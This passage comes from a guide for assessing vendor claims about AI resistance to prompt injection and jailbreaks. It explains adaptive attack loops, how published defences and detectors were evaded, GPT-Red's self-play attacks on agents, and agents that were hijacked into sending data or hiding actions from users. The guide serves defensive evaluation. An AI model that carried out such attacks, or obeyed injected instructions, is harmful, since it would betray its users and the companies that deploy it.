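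Cisco sells security products and concludes that customers need protections outside the model, such as filters that run while the model is in use, so independent replication would be valuable. Cisco tested models without the filters and instructions that a finished product would add, and it deliberately included prompts that were likely to succeed. It also sorted its single-turn and multi-turn attacks into different content categories, so part of the gap between the columns may reflect what the attackers asked for. Comparisons between models within a column are safer, and they are enough to show that a single-turn ranking can mislead a buyer whose product will be used for multi-turn conversations.

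Language coverage is harder to check from a list of attack classes. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark includes cross-language attacks, but MLCommons describes the evaluation as English-only. An assessor who sees "cross-language" on a vendor's list should ask which languages the attackers used and which the model replied in.

A test set that includes images can still cover them thinly. MLCommons tested 39 text models with 1,200 prompts across 12 hazard categories, but only five models that accept images, with 400 prompts across five categories. Jailbreaks reduced the average safety score by 19.81% for the text models and by 25.27% for the models that accept images. These results show that a good result on text leaves a substantial risk untested, but they don't establish that images are more dangerous, because so few of the models accepted images and the two groups were tested with different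 prompts.

The attacks that matter most for the email assistant are those in text that arrives through tools, and Cisco acknowledges that its prompts may under-represent them. A vendor who did well in both columns of the table would still need a separate test with instructions planted in emails.

### Attacks the defence had already seen

Developers should train their defences on known attacks. But if the red team then tests the defence with the same attacks, a good result shows only that the defence stops those attacks. It is weak evidence that the defence would stop other attacks in the same classes.

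In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how far such training carries over. This earlier paper by the same four researchers is about a different defence from PIPETTE, the subject of the press coverage in November. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on stock injections and injections from RL-Hammer, after which similar attacks succeeded less often. The average success rate of static attacks kept out of the training also fell, from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one family of these attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. A test on the training attacks alone would have revealed neither change.

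An assessor should ask which attacks the developer used to train the model, tune the filters or choose the thresholds, and then look at the results for the other attacks. The MLCommons safety benchmark has a practice set for developers and an official set that it withholds so that nobody can tune a model to it. However, version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark took its harmful requests from the practice set. A developer could have trained a model to refuse those requests without knowing which attacks MLCommons would apply to them.

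For PIPETTE, He and colleagues trained on one collection of agent tasks and tested on others. They disclose that the training tasks share some tools with one of the test collections, and that some of the attackers' goals are similar. If a vendor gives this much detail, the assessor can judge how unfamiliar the test attacks were.

Static attacks may not show which of two trained defences is stronger, even when the attacks are new to both. He et al. compared two such defences, PIPETTE and SecOPD, on the model Qwen3.6-27B. Five static attacks had an average success rate of 0.48% against PIPETTE and 0.52% against SecOPD. The researchers then used an adaptive attack, in which a program rewrote its injection after each failure, for up to 248 attempts per case. It succeeded in 2 of 40 cases against PIPETTE and 12 of 40 against SecOPD.

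The static rates come from 420 cases per attack and the adaptive rates from the 40 known weak spots, so adaptation doesn't explain all of the rise from half a percent. But both defences faced the same 40 cases, and a buyer who saw only the static results would have had no reason to prefer either. The researchers tested their own defence against a fairly weak attacker, which used a model with 4 billion parameters and had no instructions about how PIPETTE works. They accept that an attacker with a larger budget might succeed more often.

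### The assistant's twenty techniques

Suppose the vendor of the email assistant agrees to describe its 20 techniques but not to release the attack texts. The assessor sorts them by mechanism into four classes. Nine use personas or fictional settings, six encode the request, three rely on a claim of special authority, and two restate the request in technical language. Under Goel and colleagues' three-way scheme, the same techniques would fall into only two classes, templates and encodings, because none uses a program to search for effective text. The vendor compiled the list from published jailbreaks the previous October, so "known attack classes" means a few kinds of jailbreak that were public on that date.

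The 1,000 attempts use only 20 techniques, never in combination, and the vendor confirms that its testers typed every attempt into the chat. None of this counts against Claim A, but the test set could not have refuted Claim B because no attack arrived in an email.

The assessor then asks about training and learns that in February, a month before the test, the vendor tuned its filter on a public collection of jailbreaks that contained 14 of the 20 techniques. This doesn't undermine Claim A either. But a buyer who hopes that other attacks in the four classes will also fail can rely only on the results for the remaining six techniques, which account for 300 of the 1,000 attempts. If those six are the encodings, the evidence about unfamiliar attacks comes from only one class.

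The vendor could fix much of this with little work. It could plant instructions in test emails, using ten injection techniques it had not used for tuning, and include some emails in the other languages the company's customers write in. The buyer would learn more about Claim B from fifty such emails than from another thousand typed jailbreaks.

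## Checking whether the attackers adapted to the defence

The vendor of the email assistant chose all 1,000 attacks before the test began and never changed them, so the test was static. In an adaptive test, the attackers see how the defence responds and revise their attacks to get past it, as a real attacker would. A product that does very well in a static test can still do very badly in an adaptive one, so an assessor needs to know which kind a vendor ran and how hard the attackers tried.

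### Three ways to depart from a tested attack

The smallest change an attacker can make is to reword a tested technique. Suppose one technique the vendor tested is claiming special authority, and the sender claimed to be a senior manager in all 50 test messages. An attacker could claim to be an auditor instead. Since all 50 failed, a similar message would probably fail too. But attackers drop the wordings that fail badly and develop the ones that come close, so they may reach a wording quite unlike the 50 examples.

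An attacker might adapt further by combining tested techniques in a new way, such as encoding a claim of authority and placing it inside a fictional setting. The vendor tried its techniques one at a time, so its results don't directly show how the defence handles combinations. One technique can also remove the reason another failed. For example, if a filter recognizes claims of authority by their vocabulary, encoding the claim hides that vocabulary.

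A static test gives almost no evidence about a new technique, because the technique works by a mechanism absent from the test set. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1 to put its developer's instructions above a user's, yet the injections that imitate a model's own reasoning nearly always succeeded against it. According to OpenAI's technical paper on GPT-Red, researchers outside the company discovered the same technique at about the same time, so a developer can't assume that it alone knows about a new attack.

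### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) is a large comparison of static and adaptive testing by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The team attacked 12 existing defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

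Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts of the text so that the model gives them more weight, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside text, and RPO adds an instruction automatically optimized to prevent jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters meant to detect attacks. Data Sentinel and MELON depend on a secret. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a hidden key and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the system treats the text as an attack.

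All the attacks followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how close each one comes to the goal, keeps the best and uses them to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop with four kinds of attacker:

- a program that used the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to a text would help
- a language model that the researchers trained by rewarding it for successful attacks
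- a search program in which one language model rewrote earlier attempts and another graded them from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries per scenario
- more than 500 people, who entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers did not try every attacker on every defence. They chose the ones they expected to work best.

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated tasks for agents. The search program succeeded 96% of the time. When Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard attack, it succeeded only 5% of the time, so a difference in test conditions doesn't explain the gap. The trained attacker beat Circuit Breakers and StruQ in every case and RPO in 98% of cases. Against Data Sentinel, it got the model to do the attacker's task about as accurately as if there had been no defence.

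The other seven defences can be added to any model. The researchers tested them on AgentDojo with several models, and the table gives the attack success rates for two of those models. The static attack was a single standard template, while the search program counted as successful if any of its queries worked.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
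|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard and MELON each cut the static attack's success rate from 30% to zero, but the search program beat them in 71% and 89% of scenarios, respectively. The static result alone would therefore mislead a buyer. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never worked even without a defence, so a filter that did nothing would also have scored 0%. An assessor should therefore ask how often the same attacks succeeded with the defence switched off.

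Nasr and colleagues caution that their rates are not necessarily comparable across defences. They followed each defence's original evaluation, so the tasks and the definitions of success differ. Even within AgentDojo, they had to leave out some tasks for Protect AI Detector. The results are good evidence that each defence is weaker than its static score suggested, but not that one defence is better than another.

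The gap between static and adaptive rates also has two causes. The search program could revise its attack, and it could try hundreds of times. Many attempts would have helped even an attacker who learned nothing from them. Still, the program rarely needed all its attempts. Where it succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence.

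The study doesn't show that every possible defence fails. The researchers left out systems that fix an agent's plan before the agent reads any outside text, because an injection cannot change the plan and so is bound to fail in most of the scenarios they used. Such systems suit only some tasks. An assistant that must decide what to do after reading an email, for example, cannot plan everything beforehand.

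The human contestants did even better than the search program. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded in each one, while the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, since up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the program made only one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other two. Most attempts failed. In one challenge that combined Spotlighting with GPT-5 Mini, fewer than 1% of submissions worked. A vendor could quote that figure as evidence of strong resistance, even though contestants had beaten the system.

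The search program tried encodings, other languages, unusual formats and various disguises. The researchers noticed no completely new strategy among its attacks, which succeeded through new wordings and combinations of known techniques. The email assistant brochure's claim about "known" attacks is therefore weaker than it seems, because a defence can resist a fixed list of known attacks and still fail when someone adapts them.

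### Why testers relied on fixed lists

Researchers who studied image classifiers had learned this lesson years earlier, when variants of simple, known attacks kept breaking new defences. A program that needed little computing power could search for a damaging change to a picture far better than any person could, so breaking a new defence mostly meant adjusting the code to that defence and running it. Searching for an attack on a language model is harder, because text changes by whole words, while the colours in a picture can change slightly. One well-known program makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries, to optimize a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Because such attacks are slow and unreliable, many developers reused published prompts or ran a generic attack with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image research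 a decade earlier.

### Attacks written for one model

A US government test from January 2025 comes closer to isolating the effect of adaptation. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes attacks on agents running on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the best performers on AgentDojo. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on some tasks in a simulated workplace and measured their success on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

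The red-teamers finished writing the attacks before they saw the final tasks, so they could not tailor them to each one. AgentDojo normally scores a single attempt, so repeated attempts probably don't explain the attacks' success either. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and Slack environments, although the team wrote them for the workplace environment. An attacker who has studied the model may therefore not need to know much about the product built on it.

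Repeated attempts raise the success rate further. Across five malicious tasks, such as running a harmful script or emailing a security code to a stranger, the average rate rose from 57% to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. An attack that fails once can succeed later because a model's output varies from run to run.

The red-teamers adapted these attacks to one model. If a vendor takes them from the published collection and replays them against a different model, the test is static again. A vendor's statement that it used "adaptive attacks" is therefore not enough, and the assessor should ask what the attackers adapted them to.

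### When an adaptive test is too weak

Even attackers who target the right defence may not try hard enough. JBShield is a jailbreak detector that checks a model's internal activity for two signals, one associated with harmful content and one with jailbreaking, and flags a prompt only if both are strong. Its developers ran an adaptive test in which they modified a standard attack program to weaken the first signal and strengthen the second, and they reported an attack success rate of 0% on the model Llama-3-8B.

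Derya and Sunar (2026) tried another adaptive attack in *Revisiting JBShield*. Simple changes to the attack did not work consistently, so they developed three versions, each designed to fix the weaknesses of the one before. The final version pushes the first signal below its threshold and leaves the other alone. It succeeded 46.2% of the time on average and 53.4% at best. The original result therefore showed only that one adaptive attack had failed.

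Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement detector and attacked it themselves with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times the computation. This result is more informative than JBShield's 0% because it includes what the attacker knew and how much more computation the attack needed. But Derya and Sunar built both the detector and the attack on it, and JBShield's developers had also failed to break their own work. An assessor should treat the 7% as provisional until someone else has tried to break the detector.

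### GPT-Red and the models trained against it

A developer can also train a model to be the adaptive attacker. OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 through self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models learn from each other. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this as for the reinforcement learning for its recent GPT-5 models.

In each round, the training program gives a defending model a task, such as searching the web. It gives GPT-Red control of one piece of outside text, such as a single search result, and a goal, for instance making the defender send out private data. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tries them on the defender, analyzes the responses and submits a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, such as those that alter text a real attacker could not reach. If the attack is valid, the defender continues its task with the planted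 text in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it ignores the attack and completes its task. The program then updates both models and starts another round.

The choice of defenders affects what the attacker learns. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow group of tricks, so OpenAI used many defenders. When OpenAI trained an early version of the attacker against nine defenders, an attack that beat one did not always beat the others, which suggests that the attacker was finding weaknesses particular to each model.

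OpenAI reports that GPT-Red could break nearly every older model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. It also worked against a live product, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the machine and a simulation to practise on. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it also for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

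Practice on the target explains part of this strength. In the contest scenarios where GPT-Red far outperformed human red-teamers, an ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote attacks without testing them. It did much better when it could test them on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. OpenAI adds that GPT-Red is not better than humans at everything, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it never considers.

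OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections in environments that OpenAI had kept out of the training. This is a large improvement, and research on image recognition gives good reason to take the method seriously. Nasr and colleagues observe that the training that gave meaningful robustness in that field kept generating new attacks as the model learned, although it worked only against the types of attack used in the training.

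Because of that condition, resistance to GPT-Red is weaker evidence than resistance to an equally strong independent attacker. GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so it could have learned the patterns in those attacks. If GPT-Red rarely uses a certain kind of attack, both the training and the test will contain few examples of it. The failure rate could then be 0.05% whether or not GPT-5.6 resists that kind of attack. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations, and jailbreaks.

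OpenAI made the test harder by training GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's indirect attacks and testing it on the stronger half. It also withheld whole sets of tasks from training, including all agentic coding tasks. On these tests, the share of attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted rose above 50% and reached 89% at best, so between about a tenth and a half still worked. These attacks were of a different type from the direct injections, and OpenAI says that scoring errors prevent any model from reaching 100% on some tests. Even so, the 0.05% figure alone gives too favourable a picture.

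OpenAI also had GPT-Red repeat the contest scenarios against its newer models. Each model resisted the attacks better than the one before, and the attack success rate for GPT-5.6 was below 4%. But Sol was hardly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on Gray Swan's benchmark. Attackers with up to 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol and 20.8% against GPT-5.5, according to a passage from Anthropic that Schneier quotes. These rates count any success within 15 attempts, while OpenAI's figure is an average over attempts, so the levels are not directly comparable. Still, the two tests suggest different amounts of improvement from the latest round of training.

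Anthropic competes with OpenAI and published the comparison to show that its own model did better. An assessor would also want to know whether the benchmark's attacks were written for Sol or reused from other models. Still, the comparison suggests that progress against GPT-Red may not fully carry over to attacks from other sources. TechRepublic similarly notes that OpenAI's results come from the company's own framework and still need independent tests.

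A benchmark can also lose its independence if developers train on its attacks. Gray Swan gives leading developers some of the attacks that contestants used on their models, so that the developers can train defences, and withholds others to protect the benchmark. If a vendor reports a good score on attacks from an outside source, the assessor should ask whether the developer had already received them.

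### Unlimited attackers and stated costs

Vendors can reasonably object that such research assumes an unrealistic attacker. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers ample computing power and, in some tests, full knowledge of the defence. When they attacked filters, their search program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger who emails the assistant would never see that score. Someone who sends the same fraudulent email to 100,000 companies is also unlikely to devote a day of computing to one of them. A product that stops mass attackers like this may be worth buying, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

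They reply that they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that a system can be secure because an attack would take more computing power than anyone has, as with good encryption, but not because an attack would take a cluster of processors 24 hours.

Many of the attacks succeeded without generous assumptions about the attacker. The contestants beat every challenge without knowing that a defence might be in place. Against MELON, which relies on a secret, the search program succeeded 76% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B with no information about the defence, and 95% of the time when given full details of how MELON works. The details helped, but MELON's high failure rate without them shows a more basic problem than attackers learning how it works.

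The objection is still right about what a buyer needs, because few companies face an attacker with unlimited resources. A claim that covers only attackers who spend less than a certain amount can be true and useful if it states the amount. FAR.AI makes such a claim in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, with a limit of $14,000 for two models. In the safety document for GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead reports its effort, the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of automated searches for universal jailbreaks on an A100, a data-centre processor. A single A100 would need about 80 years to do this. A buyer can learn from this figure that OpenAI searched at length, but not how well its search programs worked or what a skilled person could do in a week.

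A stated cost of attack may apply only to the first attacker. If somebody spends $14,000 to find an attack and then publishes it, others can use it for almost nothing until the developer repairs the defence. The cost also has to be weighed against what an attacker stands to gain. A cost of $14,000 would deter someone who wants a free chatbot subscription, but not someone who hopes to read the correspondence about a $50 million takeover. The buyer can usually judge better than the vendor what its mail is worth to an outsider.

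### What to ask about the attackers

An assessor should first ask what the attackers knew. An attacker who has read a description of the filter and can practise on a copy of the product tests the defence much harder than one who sees only refusals. The vendor should state whether the attackers saw the filter's scores, whether they could watch the assistant's actions, and whether they revised their attacks after each failure. It should also disclose whether the developer trained the defence on attacks from the same people or program that tested it.

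A budget should include the number of attempts at each goal, the hours of work and any computing power used. It also helps to know when attacks succeeded. The search program used by Nasr and colleagues usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries. If a vendor's testers were still finding new attacks on the last day, a longer test would probably have found more.

The testers' skill is harder to establish, and the number of testers is a poor measure of it. In an open contest, many entries may come from beginners, who lower the success rate per attempt without making the product safer. The assessor can ask which comparable systems the same testers have broken, and how often they succeeded against this product with the defence switched off. If they rarely succeeded even then, their failure against the finished product is weak evidence that the defence works.

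Finally, the assessor should ask what the attackers stood to gain. Employees who test a product a week before its launch may have little reason to want an attack to succeed, while outsiders who earn a bounty for each flaw have a strong one. Contest rules also affect which attacks people try. The contest run by Nasr and colleagues awarded $200 for the shortest successful text in each challenge and took points off for length. This encouraged contestants to keep refining attacks that already worked but gave them less reason to try long, elaborate ones.

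Suppose the vendor of the email assistant honestly answers that two of its employees ran the test in a single day. They pasted in the prepared attacks, knew nothing about the filter and received no reward for a success. At the assessor's request, the vendor repeats the 1,000 attempts with the filter switched off, and only nine succeed. The model was already refusing almost all of these attacks without the filter, so the original test could show very little about what the filter adds.

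The assessor could propose a different test, based on Claim B. The vendor would hire an experienced outside tester for two weeks, give her a description of the filter and a copy of the product to practise on, and pay her a bonus for every company email she gets the assistant to send to an outside address. If she earned no bonus, the vendor could replace "strong resistance" with an account of who tried, what she knew and how long she had.

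## Working out what a low or zero success rate supports

The vendor's scorer recorded no successes in 1,000 attempts on one day in March. The buyer wants to know how often attacks will succeed against the product in use. An assessor can estimate this from the test result with simple arithmetic, but the assumptions behind the arithmetic need more care because they can change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

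### Per attempt, per scenario and within k attempts

The per-attempt rate is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. The per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, where a scenario is one task with one goal for the attacker. The rate within k attempts is the probability that an attacker who may try k times succeeds at least once. If every attempt has the same probability p of success, and the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the next, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The rate within k attempts is therefore

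1 − (1 − p)^k.

For example, a rate of 1% per attempt becomes about 10% within 10 attempts and 63% within 100.

A success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Dziemian and colleagues describe the public injection contest behind Gray Swan's benchmark in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Contestants could try an attack and read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. After removing duplicates, the organizers had 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. They divided successes by attempts to get an overall success rate of 3.2%. Dividing by submissions would have given 12.8%.

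Per-attempt and per-scenario rates can also give very different impressions of one model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest per-attempt rate in the contest, 0.5%, but contestants got it to carry out 13 of the 37 targeted harmful behaviours at least once.

### Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts

The system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document that Anthropic published with the model, gives enough detail to test the formula. Gray Swan's benchmark consists of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in 15 would succeed with probability 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%. Anthropic reported 2.0% for 15 attempts. Rounding can't account for the whole gap, since even a single-attempt rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

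The table shows the same thing happening with other models. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, which The Decoder reported in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
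| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The likely explanation is that successes cluster in some scenarios. Imagine 100 scenarios with an average success rate of 0.2% per attempt. If all 100 are equally weak, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds 3.0% of the time. If instead one scenario has a rate of 20% and the other 99 can't be broken, the average per attempt is still 0.2%, but 15 attempts succeed 96% of the time in the weak scenario and never elsewhere, for an average of about 1.0%. Further attempts mostly repeat successes in a scenario the attacker has already broken. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this by letting the success probability vary between harmful requests. It treats repeated attempts on one request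 separately from attempts on freshly drawn requests.

Anthropic's other tests show the clustering directly. Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and succeeded 0.56% of the time against Opus 5 with extended thinking on. If those successes had been independent, about 27 scenarios would have had at least one, but only 13 did. In 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded in 0.54% of attempts (about 15 out of 2,800), all in the same scenario. The success rate in that scenario was about 7.5% per attempt, which would give an attacker with 15 attempts roughly a 69% chance of at least one success. The average would greatly understate the risk for a buyer whose product resembles that scenario.

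One rate can improve while the other worsens after a safeguard is added. When Anthropic added a filter that inspects tool results, Shade's per-attempt success rate against another model, Claude Mythos 5, fell from 0.45% to 0.41% in the coding test, but the number of scenarios it broke rose from 8 to 11. Chance may explain both changes. An assessor should still ask for both numbers, preferably with a count for each scenario.

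Gray Swan has since begun to publish results itself, in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* relays TechCrunch's reporting on it. On prompt injection, attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. The rate for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%. If attempts were independent, running the formula backwards from Argon's 2.3% would give a single-attempt rate of about 0.16%. Clustering would make the true single-attempt rate higher, but it can't exceed 2.3%.

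### What zero successes can rule out

A test with no successes doesn't show that the true rate is zero. It does make high rates implausible. If the true rate is p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to reject any p that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

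1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

Fifty attempts without a success give a 95% upper bound of 5.8% on the true success rate, and 1,000 give 0.3%. With one success in n attempts, the bound is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n. The 95% describes how often the method's bound holds across repeated tests, not the probability that the true rate lies below this particular bound. If the true rate were exactly at the bound for zero successes, a test of that size would still produce no successes one time in twenty.

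In the browser test that prompted The Decoder to ask whether Opus 5 had solved injection, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/129), or 2.3%. The attacker had ten attempts in each scenario, so the bound applies to the chance of breaking a new scenario of the same kind within ten attempts. The bound can't be lowered to 0.23% by counting all 1,290 attempts as independent, because successes clustered in a few scenarios when Anthropic ran the test without safeguards. In that run, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, all in 11 scenarios, whereas independent successes at that rate would have reached about 40 scenarios.

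The zero Anthropic obtained also applies only to auto mode, which combines a filter on incoming data with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. A buyer who builds a browser agent on Opus 5 without equivalent safeguards should start from 11 broken scenarios out of 129, or 8.5%.

### Fifty wordings of twenty techniques

The email vendor used 50 wordings of each of 20 techniques. Wordings of one technique tend to fail together, so the 1,000 attempts were not independent and do not support the bound of 0.3% per attempt that 1,000 independent attempts would.

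Survey statisticians have the same difficulty when they interview several people in one household, and they correct for it with the design effect. If each group contains m attempts, and the outcomes within a group have correlation ρ, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent attempts that would be equally informative. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the vendor's 1,000 attempts are about as informative as 93 independent ones. The table shows the resulting bounds.

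| Assumption about rewordings | Equivalent independent attempts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Each wording is independent (ρ = 0) | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Wordings are partly alike (ρ = 0.2) | 93 | 3.2% |
| Rewordings add nothing (ρ = 1) | 20 | 14% |

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and the vendor's result can't confirm it because a table of zeros contains no information about correlation. The repeat test with the filter off is more helpful because nine attempts succeeded. A standard estimate of the correlation is about 0.16 if all nine used the same technique, and about zero if each used a different one. The assessor can ask the vendor which techniques they used, though the correlation may change when the filter is on.

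With ρ at 0.2, even an unlimited number of wordings for each of the 20 techniques would provide only as much evidence as 100 independent attempts. Adding techniques helps much more, which fits the finding by He and colleagues that the size of an attack collection is a poor guide to its value.

### Scorers that miss successes

The bounds also assume that the scorer notices every success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for what happens when it does not. If a is the true success rate, h the share of real successes that the scorer catches, and f the share of failures that it wrongly flags, the expected measured rate is

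h × a + f × (1 − a).

The vendor's scorer flagged nothing, so its only possible errors are missed successes. If it misses 30% of successes, h is 0.7, and the assessor should divide the bounds by 0.7, which raises 0.3% to 0.43% and 3.2% to about 4.5%. A 30% miss rate is realistic, since Timm and colleagues measured 23.6% for their own three scorers.

This correction is adequate if the scorer misses successes at random, but a scorer may miss every success of one kind. Suppose the vendor's program reads only the assistant's reply to the user, and an injected email gets the assistant to forward a contract and then write an ordinary summary. The program would record the attack as a failure every time, so running more attempts would not reveal the error.

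The definition of success can also lower a rate. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, most attacks counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final response concealed this from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts. It concealed the action in only about 53% of those attempts, so the published rate was 8.5%. The organizers had good reasons to study concealment, but a company worried about losing its email would care about the 16%.

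### Small rates and large numbers

A low success rate can still mean many successful attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. At that rate, a million such attempts would produce 500 successes, and an attacker who needs only one would have an even chance of getting it after about 1,400 independent attempts. Dziemian and colleagues make a similar point about agents that process thousands of outside inputs a day, although most of those inputs are harmless.

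To use a bound, the buyer therefore needs to estimate how many attacks to expect. If a company receives 2,000 hostile emails a year, a rate of 0.3% would mean 6 successful attacks, and a rate of 3.2% would mean 64. The vendor's test is compatible with either figure, depending on what one assumes about the rewordings.

### Estimating how much the test missed

The calculations so far cover attacks like those in the test. A buyer also wants to know how many techniques the testers never came across. Ecologists have a similar problem when they collect insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they missed. If many species appear only once in the sample, the ecologists have probably missed many others, but few are likely to be missing if every species appears dozens of times.

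Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good turned this idea into a formula. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces it through their work on the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War. If n is the number of observations and f₁ the number of species seen exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation belongs to a new species is

f₁ / n.

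Marcel Böhme, a software-testing researcher, applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to a piece of software to find faults. Until then, people who ran a fuzzer for a week without finding anything had no principled way to estimate the remaining risk. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an individual animal, whose species is the path the input takes through the software, together with whether the software crashed.

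In his example, a fuzzer tested a widely used image-processing library. After 12 hours it had generated 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it had generated 124.8 million inputs, with 95 such paths, and the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. The library never crashed. Since a first crash would count as a new species, the chance of a crash on the next input could be no higher than these estimates.

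A red team can use the same method if it records the technique behind every attempt. Suppose the outside tester hired for Claim B makes 400 attempts without a success, and 12 of her techniques appear exactly once. The estimated chance that her next attempt would use a new technique, or succeed with an old one, is 12/400, or 3%. Böhme also estimates the number of unseen species as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of species seen exactly once and exactly twice. If six of her techniques appear twice, this gives 144/12, or about 12 techniques that she might have found with more time. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applies a related estimator to language models, using the items a model produces only once or twice to estimate how much of its knowledge is missing from its output.

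The Good-Turing estimate can be badly wrong when testers work from a fixed list. The email vendor used each of its 20 techniques 50 times, so none appeared exactly once and the estimate is 0/1,000, or zero. The employees were pasting in prepared attacks and had no opportunity to discover other techniques, so the zero is not evidence that none exist. If the vendor counted each wording as a separate technique, all 1,000 would appear exactly once and the estimate would be 100%. An assessor should accept such an estimate only if the testers were free to try new things and someone fixed the definition of a technique beforehand.

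The simple estimate also assumes that the chance of each discovery stays the same throughout the test, but that chance can rise when testers learn as they go. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, point out that when a fuzzer uses feedback from the software, its chance of finding a particular error rises during the test. They call this adaptive bias and propose estimators that correct for it. A human red-teamer who studies each refusal also improves, so an estimate based on her first week may be too low for her second.

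### Attackers who choose their own attacks

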